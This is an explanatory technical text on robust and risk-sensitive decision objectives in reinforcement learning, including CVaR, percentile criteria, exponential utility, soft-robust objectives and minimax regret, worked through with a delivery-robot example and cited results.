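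The Bellman equation assumes that the value of a state does not depend on the past. Here the agent averages over two models, and the probability of a path to C can depend on the model. The path through A has probability 0 under the nominal model and ½ under the worst-case model, whereas the path through B has probability ½ under both. To choose well in C, the agent therefore needs to know which path it took. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If there are two possibilities at each step, there are more than a million paths after 20 steps.

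Grand-Clément reports that maximising an equally weighted sum of returns is NP-hard even with two fixed models, if their transition probabilities differ. A designer can still calculate the nominal and worst-case returns of a few candidate policies, as Goyal and Grand-Clément did for machine repair and drug doses. The designer can then compare the policies' weighted sums, but a policy outside this set may be a better compromise.

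### The delivery robot again

Applied to the delivery robot's three policies, the weighted sum gives the following results, where λ is the weight on the mean return:

| Weight on the mean | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.21 | Stay in depot |
| About 0.21 to 0.98 | Main road |
| Above about 0.98 | Shortcut |

Most weights therefore select the main road, which already seemed the prudent choice. An operator does not have to decide between 0.4 and 0.8, because both weights select that road.

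However, a weighted sum can miss a reasonable policy. Suppose the robot could also use a side street, with a mean return of 4 and a worst-case return of 2.5. No other policy is better on both measures, but the side street never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weight. To select it, the operator has to set a minimum instead, for example by choosing the policy with the highest mean return among those whose worst-case return is at least 2.5. Choosing randomly between the depot and the main road would not meet this minimum, because the robot could still get a return of 2.

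The weighted sum, like the worst-case criterion, does not depend on how likely the worst case is. If the probability of a bridge failure fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, the robot would still prefer the main road for any weight between about 0.21 and 0.97.

### Training with a floor under the worst case

Andam and colleagues use a minimum instead of a weight to train neural-network policies against false sensor readings. Their method RaC-Mono (September 2026) maximises the nominal return, provided that the worst-case return does not fall below that of the current policy:

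max over π of N(π), subject to W(π) ≥ W(πₖ)

where πₖ is the policy before the k-th update. Worst-case return here means the expected return under the most damaging permitted readings. If training improves the worst-case return, the minimum for the next update rises with it.

Calculating W exactly would be too slow, so they derive an estimate C(π) that is never higher than the change W(π) − W(πₖ). If C(π) is at least 0, the worst-case return cannot have fallen. Training then maximises N(π) + mC(π), where the multiplier m changes after each batch of data:

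m ← max { 0, m − νC(π) }

Here ν is a small step size. When C is negative, m rises and the agent emphasises robustness more, while a positive C lowers m and lets the agent pursue nominal return. Earlier methods kept this weight fixed throughout training.

In practice the minimum is not guaranteed. The full formula for C includes a penalty for large policy changes, which the researchers leave out because it could make updates overly conservative. They prove a limit on how far the worst-case return can then fall in one update, but the limit is very loose. Suppose that γ = 0.99, that no action raises or lowers the value under attack by more than 1, and that an update changes the action probabilities by an average total variation of 0.01. The limit would still allow the worst-case return to fall by as much as 198.

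Two related methods, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, instead limit the gap between nominal and worst-case return to a fraction η of the current nominal return. They estimate the gap with bounds related to SA-Reg and Radial. The table shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return across the three families of attack:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-Mono | 5335 / 4670 | 2782 / 1157 | 4434 / 1603 |
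| RaC-SA | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |

On HalfCheetah, only these three of the eight methods Andam and colleagues tested are Pareto efficient. RaC-Mono's return was higher than that of WocaR-RL with SA-Reg, the most similar fixed-weight method, by 548 without an attack and 273 under attack.

RaC-Mono did less well elsewhere. On Hopper, its return under attack almost matched that of WocaR-RL with SA-Reg, but its undisturbed return was 365 lower. On Walker2d, its return was 366 lower under attack and 2,841 lower undisturbed. Andam and colleagues suggest that steady improvement in the worst case may be too weak a requirement on its own. An untrained policy has a low worst-case return, so the required minimum starts low, and the constraint doesn't require the agent to exceed it.

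Limiting the gap worked better on Walker2d. RaC-SA's return was 366 lower than SA-Reg's when undisturbed but 3,465 higher under attack. On Hopper, however, RaC-SA did worse than SA-Reg on both measures. Many of these returns varied widely between episodes, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

These methods adjust the multiplier automatically, but the designer still has to choose η, and its effect is hard to predict. When Andam and colleagues raised η from 20% to 50%, RaC-SA's return under one family of attacks fell from 4,564 to 1,679 on Walker2d but rose from 4,435 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah.

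### Who should choose the weight

Xu and Mannor let the decision maker choose the weight λ. They argue that people's preferences are usually too complicated to write down in advance, so it is better to show someone the whole trade-off curve than to ask for a weight. An owner who sees that adding 1.97 to the nominal cost improves the worst case by 3.60 can judge whether that is worth it without knowing what λ means.

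If the decision maker does have to state a weight, it helps to convert it into the most nominal return they would give up for one unit of worst-case return. For a weight of λ, this limit is (1 − λ)/λ. It is 1 at λ = 0.5 and about 3.75 at λ = 0.21, which is the rate at which the robot gives up nominal return by moving from the main road to the depot. An operator who could not replace the robot can reasonably accept a higher limit.

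A weight makes sense only for a particular definition of the worst case. With the operator's earlier uncertainty set, which allows for more rain and more bridge failures than the nominal model, the main road scores higher for weights up to about 0.54 and the shortcut scores higher above that. At a weight of 0.7, the robot therefore avoids the bridge if the worst case is the worst day, but crosses it if the worst case is the worst model. A designer who copies a weight from a project that defines the worst case differently may get a very different level of caution.

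The person who runs the training is not necessarily the right person to choose how much nominal return to give up for a better worst case. Engineers can estimate the trade-off curve and explain which dangers the uncertainty set covers, but the right choice depends on who bears the losses. If a failed crossing only destroys the robot, the operator bears the losses from both caution and accidents, and can weigh one against the other. If the robot could fall on someone walking under the bridge, the operator gains from the shortcut while another person bears much of the risk. The operator's preferences are then a poor basis for setting the weight on worst-case return, and the people at risk have a strong claim to a say in it.

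## Objectives that weigh bad outcomes by probability

A weighted sum of nominal and worst-case return gives the worst case the same weight whether it happens once in a hundred days or once in a million. Several other objectives take its probability into account. A designer can apply them to the return of a single run, which varies by chance, or, when unsure which model is true, to a policy's expected return, which varies between the candidate models. In this section, worst-case return means the lowest possible return when the objective is applied to single runs, and the lowest expected return over the candidate models when it is applied to expected returns.

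### The percentile criterion

The percentile criterion ranks policies by the return they reach with a chosen level of confidence. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied it for uncertain rewards and transitions. The agent solves

max over π and y of y, subject to Pr[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ

where P is a model drawn from the designer's posterior distribution. With δ = 0.1, the best y is the 10th percentile of the policy's expected return.

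Delage and Mannor showed that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and that others are intractable. If the rewards are uncertain and follow a joint normal distribution, a policy's expected return is also normally distributed, because it is linear in the rewards. Its 10th percentile is then the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations, which the agent can maximise by standard convex optimisation. If the transitions are uncertain, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general.

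A weakness of percentiles, and of Heger's α-value, is that a rare loss may not affect them, however large it is. For the delivery robot, the 10th percentile of daily returns is 10 for the shortcut, 7 for the main road and 3 for the depot, so the operator picks the shortcut. The size of the loss from a bridge failure has no effect on the 10th percentile, because the probability of a failure is only 1%.

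A percentile over models can also exclude a disastrous outcome, which can make the percentile criterion less cautious than the ordinary objective. Suppose the operator sees a 5% chance that the bridge is badly corroded and fails on half of all days, and otherwise trusts the nominal model. The shortcut's expected return is −45.2 if the bridge is corroded and 8.7 if it is sound. Its 10th percentile is 8.7, which is higher than the main road's 6.75, so the percentile criterion favours the shortcut. But its average over the two models is only about 6.0, so an operator who used the average would take the main road.

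Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the percentile criterion for ignoring both the mean and the tail below the percentile. They also point out that designers usually approximate it with a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the true model with high probability. These sets are often very large, so the resulting policies are often overly conservative, even though the criterion itself can be too bold.

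### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a random return R, it equals

CVaR_α(R) = max over w of { w − (1/α) × E[ max(w − R, 0) ] }

The best w is the return at the upper boundary of the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below w within that fraction. CVaR equals the mean return at α = 1 and approaches the worst-case return as α approaches 0.

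With α = 0.1, the robot's three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Worst 10% of outcomes | Calculation | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1% at −100, 5% at 6, 4% at 10 | (−1 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 0.1 | −3 |
| Main road | 5% at 2, 5% at 7 | (0.1 + 0.35) / 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Stay in depot | 10% at 3 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 3 |

The operator therefore takes the main road. The depot ranks first for fractions below 6.25%, the main road between 6.25% and 35%, and the shortcut above 35%. If the probability of a bridge failure fell to one in a million, the shortcut's CVaR at 10% would rise from −3 to about 8, and the robot would cross the bridge.

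For a single decision, the operator needs only the probabilities and returns of the outcomes, and the calculation is trivial.

### CVaR as a worst case with a budget

CVaR is itself a worst-case expectation, taken over a limited set of probability distributions:

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of E[ ξR ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ is a multiplier that an adversary applies to the probability of each outcome. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. For the shortcut, the adversary raises the probability of a bridge failure from 0.01 to 0.1 and that of rain from 0.05 to 0.5, which leaves 0.4 for ordinary days. The expected return is then −10 + 3 + 4 = −3, as before.

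*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this result to sequences of decisions. An adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step, but the product of its multipliers along any path may not exceed 1/α, so the more it worsens one step, the less it can worsen the others. Minimising the CVaR of the total cost is the same as minimising the expected cost against this adversary.

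So a policy chosen to guard against bad luck should also withstand some errors in the model. Chow and colleagues tested this on a grid of 3,312 states, where a vehicle had to reach a destination without hitting any of 80 obstacles. They planned on one map, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability 0.5. In 400 runs, the policy that minimised expected cost failed more than 120 times. The CVaR policy, with α = 0.11, failed only 5 times, and the cost of its successful runs was about 4% higher. Some caution therefore added little cost in this test, but without a worst-case policy for comparison, the results do not show that CVaR had a lower cost than full pessimism.

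### CVaR over several decisions

An agent that maximises the CVaR of its whole return may prefer to abandon its plan partway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the robot's road is open on nine days out of ten, and taking it gives a return of 10. When the road is closed, the robot can wait, for a return of 3, or try a muddy lane, which gives 6 with probability 0.9 and −4 otherwise.

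Before the robot sets out, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly the days when the road is closed, so the CVaR at 10% is the average return on those days. This is 5 for the lane and 3 for waiting, so the robot plans to take the lane. When it finds the road closed and recalculates the CVaR at 10%, the lane's value is −4, so it waits instead.

CVaR is not time-consistent. As *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, the principle behind the usual Bellman equations fails for CVaR, so the agent cannot find the best policy with ordinary backups.

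Applying CVaR afresh at every step makes the plan consistent but more cautious. The robot then always waits when the road is closed, which lowers its mean return from 9.5 to 9.3 and the CVaR of the whole trip from 5 to 3. The effect grows with the number of steps. Take the earlier route with 20 crossings, each with an independent 1% chance of a ten-minute wait:

| Fraction α | CVaR of the whole trip | CVaR applied at each crossing |
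|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10% | About 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1% | About 21 minutes | 200 minutes |

At 1%, the step-by-step agent plans for a wait at every crossing, as it would under the worst-case criterion. Osogami proves in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* that applying CVaR at every step is equivalent to a robust MDP in which the adversary may multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α, separately in every state. This uncertainty set is rectangular, so the adversary can apply the full factor of 100 again at each crossing. Under the whole-trip criterion, the limit of 100 covers the entire trip, and making one wait certain would reach it.

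An agent needs memory to keep to its original plan, but Chow and colleagues mention a result by Bäuerle and Ott that remembering the accumulated cost is enough. The designer can then fix the threshold w in the CVaR formula, solve an ordinary MDP with the accumulated cost as part of the state, and repeat this for other values of w. Because the accumulated cost is continuous, this can take a lot of computation.

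Chow and colleagues make the agent track the fraction α instead. When the robot finds the road closed, for example, its fraction changes from 10% to 100%, so it still takes the lane. With 21 possible fractions for each state of their grid, the computation took about two hours. Their proof that the resulting policy is optimal exchanges a minimum and a maximum, which is not valid in general. In effect, the method lets the agent adapt its later actions to how the adversary splits its budget, even though the agent cannot observe that split. The computed value may therefore be too optimistic, and the policy may not be optimal.

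### Exponential utility

Exponential utility avoids the problem of inconsistent plans. The agent maximises

−(1/θ) × log E[ exp(−θR) ]

where θ is a positive number that sets its aversion to risk. The objective approaches the mean as θ falls to 0 and the worst-case return as θ grows. For a task of fixed length without discounting, the value function satisfies

v_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/θ) × log Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × exp(−θ v_{t+1}(s′)) }

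Each backup takes little more computation than an ordinary one, and the agent needs no memory of past rewards. With discounting, θ has to shrink by a factor of γ at each step, so the best action in a state can depend on how much time has passed.

Osogami shows that this objective is also a worst case:

−(1/θ) × log E[ exp(−θR) ] = min over q of { E_q[R] + (1/θ) × KL(q, p) }

The adversary can replace the nominal distribution p with any distribution q over the same outcomes, but it incurs a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Over a sequence of decisions, it incurs a penalty at each step for the change it makes there. Osogami prints the weight of the penalty as the risk parameter instead of its inverse. This must be a slip, because the objective approaches the mean as that parameter falls to 0, so the penalty for changing the distribution must grow.

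For the delivery robot, the shortcut is best if θ is below about 0.017, the main road is best between about 0.017 and about 3, and the depot is best above that. At θ = 0.02, the adversary raises the probability of a bridge failure from 1% to about 8%, and the shortcut is worth 5.9, compared with 6.7 for the main road.

The adversary concentrates on the largest losses because it multiplies each outcome's probability by an amount proportional to exp(−θR). If a bridge failure gave a return of −1,000 instead of −100, the shortcut's mean return would be −0.3 and its CVaR at 10% would be −93. Its value under exponential utility with θ = 0.02 would be about −770, close to the worst case.

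The right θ also depends on the units of return. If the operator switched from dollars to cents, θ would have to fall by a factor of 100 to keep the decisions the same. This makes θ harder to choose than a fraction such as 10%.

### Nested sets of models

CVaR and exponential utility start from a full probability distribution, but a designer may have only rough confidence levels. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let the designer specify a series of uncertainty sets, each inside the next, with a confidence level for each. A distribution over models is admissible if it agrees with all these levels. The agent solves

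max over π, min over μ in M, of E[ R(π, P) ], with P drawn from μ

where M is the set of admissible distributions. The adversary chooses a distribution over models instead of a single model.

Suppose the robot's operator is at least 50% confident in a narrow set, at least 90% confident in a wider one, and certain of the widest:

| Set | Highest chance of rain | Highest chance of bridge failure | Shortcut, lowest expected return | Main road, lowest expected return |
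|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 50% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 7.48 | 6.60 |
| Wider, 90% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 6.22 | 6.40 |
| Widest, 100% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.70 | 6.00 |

The worst admissible distribution puts probability 0.5 on the worst model in the narrow set, 0.4 on the worst in the wider set and 0.1 on the worst in the widest. Under this distribution, the expected return is 6.60 for the shortcut and 6.46 for the main road, so the robot takes the shortcut across the bridge. An operator who planned for the worst model in the widest set would send the robot along the main road.

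An ordinary worst case over one smaller set gives the same answer. In that set, the chance of rain is at most 0.108 and the chance of bridge failure is at most 0.027. These are weighted averages of the limits in the table, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Xu and Mannor prove a reduction of this kind for MDPs, which lets the agent find the best policy in polynomial time under mild technical conditions. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the approach to a much broader class of distribution sets.

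Long tasks can be a problem for such reductions. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik note that a related 2012 result by Xu and Mannor assumes the agent visits each state at most once per run. That assumption fails for a robot that returns to the same depot every evening.

### Soft-robust objectives

Soft-robust objectives take account of the average over models as well as the bad ones. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik maximise

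(1 − λ) × E[ R(π, P) ] + λ × CVaR_α[ R(π, P) ]

where P again comes from the posterior distribution, α is the fraction of worst models, and λ is the weight on them. At λ = 0 the agent maximises its average over the models.

For the operator who suspects corrosion, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the corroded bridge accounts for half of the worst 10% of the probability, so the shortcut's CVaR is about −18.3. Combining this with the shortcut's average of 6.0 over the models gives a score of −6.1, compared with 6.75 for the main road.

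The soft-robust objective is a worst case over mixtures of models. The adversary may multiply the posterior probability of each model by any factor between 1 − λ and 1 − λ + λ/α (0.5 to 5.5 in the example). Unlike the worst-case criterion, it gives every plausible model some weight whenever λ is below 1.

In longer tasks, it matters whether a method averages transition probabilities or returns. Some earlier soft-robust methods average the transition probabilities first and plan with the resulting model, as if a new model applied at every step. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik average the returns instead, so each model stays the same for the whole run. In cancer treatment, for example, a patient's current state is evidence of how they respond to chemotherapy, but a policy can use that evidence only if the response stays the same over time.

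The order also affects how reliable the estimated return is. The policy with the highest estimate tends to return less than estimated, as happens when actions are missing from an offline dataset. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik prove that averaging the returns removes this shortfall in expectation at λ = 0 if the prior is correct. In a test with 5 states and 100 recorded transitions, planning with the observed frequencies led to a significant shortfall, and averaging the transition probabilities reduced it only slightly.

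Optimising this objective is NP-hard, even at λ = 0. One proposed algorithm finds the best deterministic policy by mixed-integer programming, which works only for small problems. The other handles larger problems by averaging the transition probabilities and then enlarging the uncertainty set until it is rectangular. This brings back some of the excess caution that the objective was meant to avoid.

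### Softening by changing the set

Apart from the percentile criterion in its exact form, all these objectives are worst cases in which the adversary has less freedom:

| Objective | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|
| CVaR of the whole return | Multiply the probability of any path by up to 1/α |
| CVaR at every step | Multiply any transition probability by up to 1/α, in every state at once |
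| Exponential utility | Change any transition probability, at a price |
| Nested sets | Choose a distribution over models that respects the confidence levels |
| Soft-robust | Multiply the probability of each model within fixed limits |

Softening the worst-case criterion therefore often means choosing a smaller or better-shaped uncertainty set. But as with a KL set, an adversary that can only multiply the model's probabilities cannot add a dangerous outcome to which the model gives zero probability.

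Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach to the percentile criterion. They take the percentile inside each backup:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of the α-percentile of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

where P is random. Repeated backups converge, and the result is a lower bound on the true percentile, so the method is still somewhat cautious. It is equivalent to a rectangular robust MDP whose uncertainty set depends on the value function.

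They compare it with credible regions, sets that contain the true model with a chosen posterior probability. In one example, a single step leads to a reward of 0.25 or −1. The 20th percentile of the expected reward is about 0.15 by exact calculation (they give 0.17), but the worst case over an 80% credible region is only 0.025. The difference grows with the number of states. With plenty of data and 95% confidence, their formula implies that a credible region extends at least 2.5 times as far as necessary in some direction with 10 states, and almost 7 times as far with 100.

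### Where the probabilities come from

Rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate, and these objectives depend heavily on them. A record of 100 days may well include no bridge failures. In that case, if the other frequencies are accurate, the shortcut's estimated CVaR at 10% is 8 instead of −3, and the robot crosses the bridge. If the record includes two failures, the estimate is −14.

Estimating tails by simulation also takes many samples. To guarantee every state's value with total error probability δ, Lobo, Zick and colleagues have to set the percentile in each backup at δ divided by the number of states. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, this means the 0.1th percentile instead of the 5th. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, their formula requires about 900 times as many posterior samples for the same accuracy. Drawing these samples takes computing time but doesn't risk accidents,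 and the resulting estimates can only be as accurate as the posterior.

The prior may also be wrong. In the corrosion example, an operator who averages over models takes the main road if the chance of corrosion is above about 3.6% and the shortcut if it is below. An engineer who has not inspected the bridge could hardly tell whether that chance is 3% or 5%.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, deal with doubtful priors by planning for the worst one in a set:

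max over π, min over β in B, of E[ R(π, P) ], with P drawn from β

They found that the resulting policies were more robust than those based on a uniform prior. But if the set B contains every possible prior, the worst prior can put all its probability on the worst model, which makes the objective the same as the plain worst-case criterion. They warn that the worst prior could also set all rewards to zero, so they measure a policy's shortfall from the best achievable return instead of its return.

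### Comparisons with the plain worst case

Lobo, Zick and colleagues compared several objectives on small problems, using a separate set of models for testing. The table gives the 5th percentile of the expected return over these models:

| Method | River swim | Inventory | Pest control, small | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile in each backup | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
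| Worst case, weighted credible region | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Worst case, plain credible region | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Worst case, Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The credible regions in the table limit the L1 distance, and the Hoeffding set comes from the general bound on sampling error described earlier. The Hoeffding set is the largest kind, and policies computed with it did worst on every problem, even though the table measures performance under bad models, where a robust policy should do well. The return of 0 on the inventory problem suggests that the agent bought no stock.

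A better-shaped set recovered much of the loss on the inventory problem, where weighting the states in the credible region raised the score from 370 to 454, almost level with the percentile method. On the river problem, the percentile method and the two credible regions were level within the margin of error, while the soft-robust policy did somewhat worse and the Hoeffding set much worse. The comparison favours the percentile method, which is designed to optimise the quantity in the table, and it doesn't show each policy's average return.

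Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik measured average returns in their pest-control problem, where a farmer chooses among five actions on the basis of 300 recorded transitions. The policy that was best for the average model had the highest mean profit but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. A robust policy based on credible regions reduced this risk, but it lowered the mean and still left a long tail of losses. The soft-robust policies offered better combinations of mean return and return under the worst models, even when the researchers shrank the robust policies' uncertainty sets to make those policies less cautious.

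Their other test simulated tumour growth, with the agent deciding each month whether to give chemotherapy. With a suitable λ, the soft-robust policy did better than a neural-network policy trained for the worst case, both on average and over the worst 10% of models. On the models used for planning, raising λ improved the worst results and lowered the mean, as intended. This pattern did not quite hold on new models, so raising λ may not provide the extra protection a designer wants.

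## Minimising regret and setting separate safety limits

Soft-robust objectives require a probability for each candidate model, which the designer may not have. Minimax regret requires none. The regret of a policy is its shortfall from the best policy for the model that turns out to be true, and the designer looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

min over π, max over P in U, of [ max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P) ]

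Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, credit this rule to the statistician Leonard Savage.

For the delivery robot, the three kinds of day can take the place of the models. The best available return is 10 on an ordinary day, 6 in heavy rain and 7 when the bridge fails, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Ordinary day | Heavy rain | Bridge failure | Largest regret |
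|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 0 | 107 | 107 |
| Main road | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stay in depot | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The robot therefore takes the main road. The worst-case criterion keeps it in the depot to gain 1 in heavy rain, but minimax regret also counts the return it would lose by staying there on an ordinary day.

Adding the same amount to every policy's return in one scenario leaves the regrets unchanged, so a scenario in which every policy does badly no longer dominates the decision. Suppose the town also has storms, with a return of −40 in the depot and −41 on either road. The storm is now the worst case for both the depot and the main road, so the worst-case criterion chooses the depot because its return is higher by 1. The main road's regret in a storm is only 1, so it still has the lowest maximum regret.

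Minimax regret can also be less cautious than the worst-case criterion when both are applied across models. Suppose again that the probability of heavy rain is between 0.05 and 0.20 and that of bridge failure is between 0.01 and 0.05. The largest regret is 2.45 for the shortcut, 2.1 for the main road and 5.7 for the depot, so minimax regret chooses the main road. If the upper limit for bridge failure were 0.045, the shortcut's largest regret would fall to 1.9 and the robot would cross the bridge. The worst-case criterion would still choose the main road, because its lowest expected return is 6, compared with 4.25 for the shortcut.

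### What regret leaves out

A policy's regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the robot could also sell umbrellas, for a return of 12 in heavy rain and −5 on any other day. The best return in heavy rain rises to 12, so the largest regret becomes 10 for the main road and 9 for the depot. Selling umbrellas has a largest regret of 15, so the robot now stays in the depot instead of taking the main road, even though it rejects the new option. Adding an option cannot reverse the order of two others under expected return or worst-case return, because each policy's score under those criteria depends only on that policy.

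Regret also leaves out losses that no listed policy can avoid. If lightning destroys the robot wherever it is, for a return of −200, every policy has zero regret in that scenario. This helps the operator choose among the three policies, but doesn't show that all of them may be unacceptable. If the operator added the option of not buying a robot, with a return of 0, every other policy would have a maximum regret of at least 200. The operator would then never buy a robot, however rare lightning is, because minimax regret, like the worst-case criterion, doesn't take probabilities into account.

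The level of the return does not matter either. A fall from 10 to 5 counts the same as a fall from −95 to −100, even if a return below −97 would bankrupt the company.

### Computing the largest regret

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, study tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Regret is then the extra cost compared with the best policy. If the model is known and the policy takes action a in state s, its regret satisfies

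reg(s) = gap(s, a) + Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) reg(s′)

where the gap is the extra expected cost of taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. In 2013 Ahmed and coauthors had proposed an approximation that compares only the immediate costs of the actions. Paying a toll of 1 to save 10 later then counts as a regret of 1, although the best policy pays the toll. Rigter and colleagues found that policies based on this approximation performed poorly.

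Their own algorithm lets an adversary choose the worst model at each step. They claim that it finds the exact minimax regret if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, but this seems too strong. Suppose a robot can take a direct route with a penalty of 5 or go to a junction with no penalty. From the junction, a bypass has a penalty of 8 and a tunnel has a penalty of either 0 or 10. A policy that takes the bypass has a regret of 8 if the tunnel's penalty is 0 and 3 if it is 10. The step-by-step calculation adds a gap of 3 at the start, calculated with a tunnel penalty of 10, to a gap of 8 at the junction, calculated with a tunnel penalty of 0. The total is 11, but the policy's regret is never more than 8. The set is rectangular because only one number is uncertain, but the lowest achievable penalty from each state still depends on the model at later states.

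Exact optimisation is intractable for uncertainty sets that are not rectangular. Rigter and colleagues weaken the adversary by making it keep the same model for n steps at a time, though this takes more computation. In tests on medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider in uncertain currents, their method generally had a lower maximum regret than the standard robust policy, and it did better as n increased. An exact search over policies without memory also did well but did not finish the medical problems within the ten-minute limit. The comparison covers only regret, so it does not show how much nominal return the policies lost.

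### Training environments that maximise regret

A designer can also use regret to generate training environments. Dennis and colleagues trained an adversary to build mazes by placing the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point. An adversary that earns the negative of the agent's return has an incentive to wall off the goal. Every policy then fails equally, as the walking robot did against pushes of 120 newtons, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

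Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which tries the same mazes. The adversary's reward is an estimate of regret, calculated as the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the first agent's average. If the goal is out of reach, both agents fail and the adversary's reward is zero. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist solves and the first agent does not. Because a quick solution gives a higher return, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest such maze, and has to build harder ones as the first agent improves.

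Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Such a policy must exist, and the gap between the lowest return for success and the highest return for failure must be larger than the range of returns within either group. Failing in a solvable maze then has a regret at least as large as that gap, whereas a policy that succeeds wherever possible has a smaller regret in every maze, including the unsolvable ones.

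In a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In another difficult maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, and PAIRED agents failed in most trials in both mazes.

A test on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, gave a similar result. The adversary applied forces to the joints, and its maximum strength rose to match the robot's. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's return to zero. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable, and the policy trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

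PAIRED only approximates regret. If the antagonist also fails in a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building that maze.

### Learning the wrong goal

Minimax regret may also help with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal the designer did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese. During training, the cheese is almost always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

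Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 0.1% of training mazes. Ignoring the cheese then lowers the mean return by at most 0.001, so ordinary training may never correct the mistake. An adversary that maximises regret would keep choosing the rare mazes until the mouse learned to look for cheese.

When the agent sees the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of this, the policy's regret is at most ε in every maze, however common that maze turns out to be after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising worst-case return does not give this guarantee if even the best policy has a low return in some mazes, because the adversary can concentrate on those mazes.

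When trained on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse learned to look for the cheese only if the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of them, whereas 1% was enough for all the regret-based methods. The most flexible adversary, which could edit mazes and was given the best possible return in each, worked well in all three test environments even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

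However, the best possible return is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze. In a task with keys and chests, this made the flexible adversary less effective than random training. The agent rarely did well in the mazes that mattered most, so the estimated regret in those mazes was too low. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare situations, so it would not help a robot whose designer forgot to penalise lava.

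### Regret against an existing policy

A company that already has a working policy may care less about the best possible policy than about not making things worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore measure each policy against this baseline:

max over π, min over P in U, of [ R(π, P) − R(π_B, P) ]

where π_B is the baseline policy. Keeping the baseline scores 0, so the chosen policy cannot score less. If U contains the true model, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the baseline's.

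A common alternative is to accept a new policy only if its lowest return over the models exceeds the baseline's highest. This test can reject a better policy because it may compare the two policies under different models, which cannot both be true. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the new policy returns −9 under one model and 11 under the other, while the baseline returns −10 and 10 respectively. The new policy fails because its lowest return, −9, is below the baseline's highest, 10, even though it returns 1 more than the baseline under each model.

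Minimising baseline regret can still produce an overly conservative policy if the baseline is overly conservative. Suppose the delivery robot has always stayed in the depot, and the operator compares policies day by day. Taking the main road returns 1 less than staying in the depot on a day of heavy rain, so the robot stays. If the operator instead compares expected returns over the models with more rain and more bridge failures, the main road is better by at least 3, and the robot takes it.

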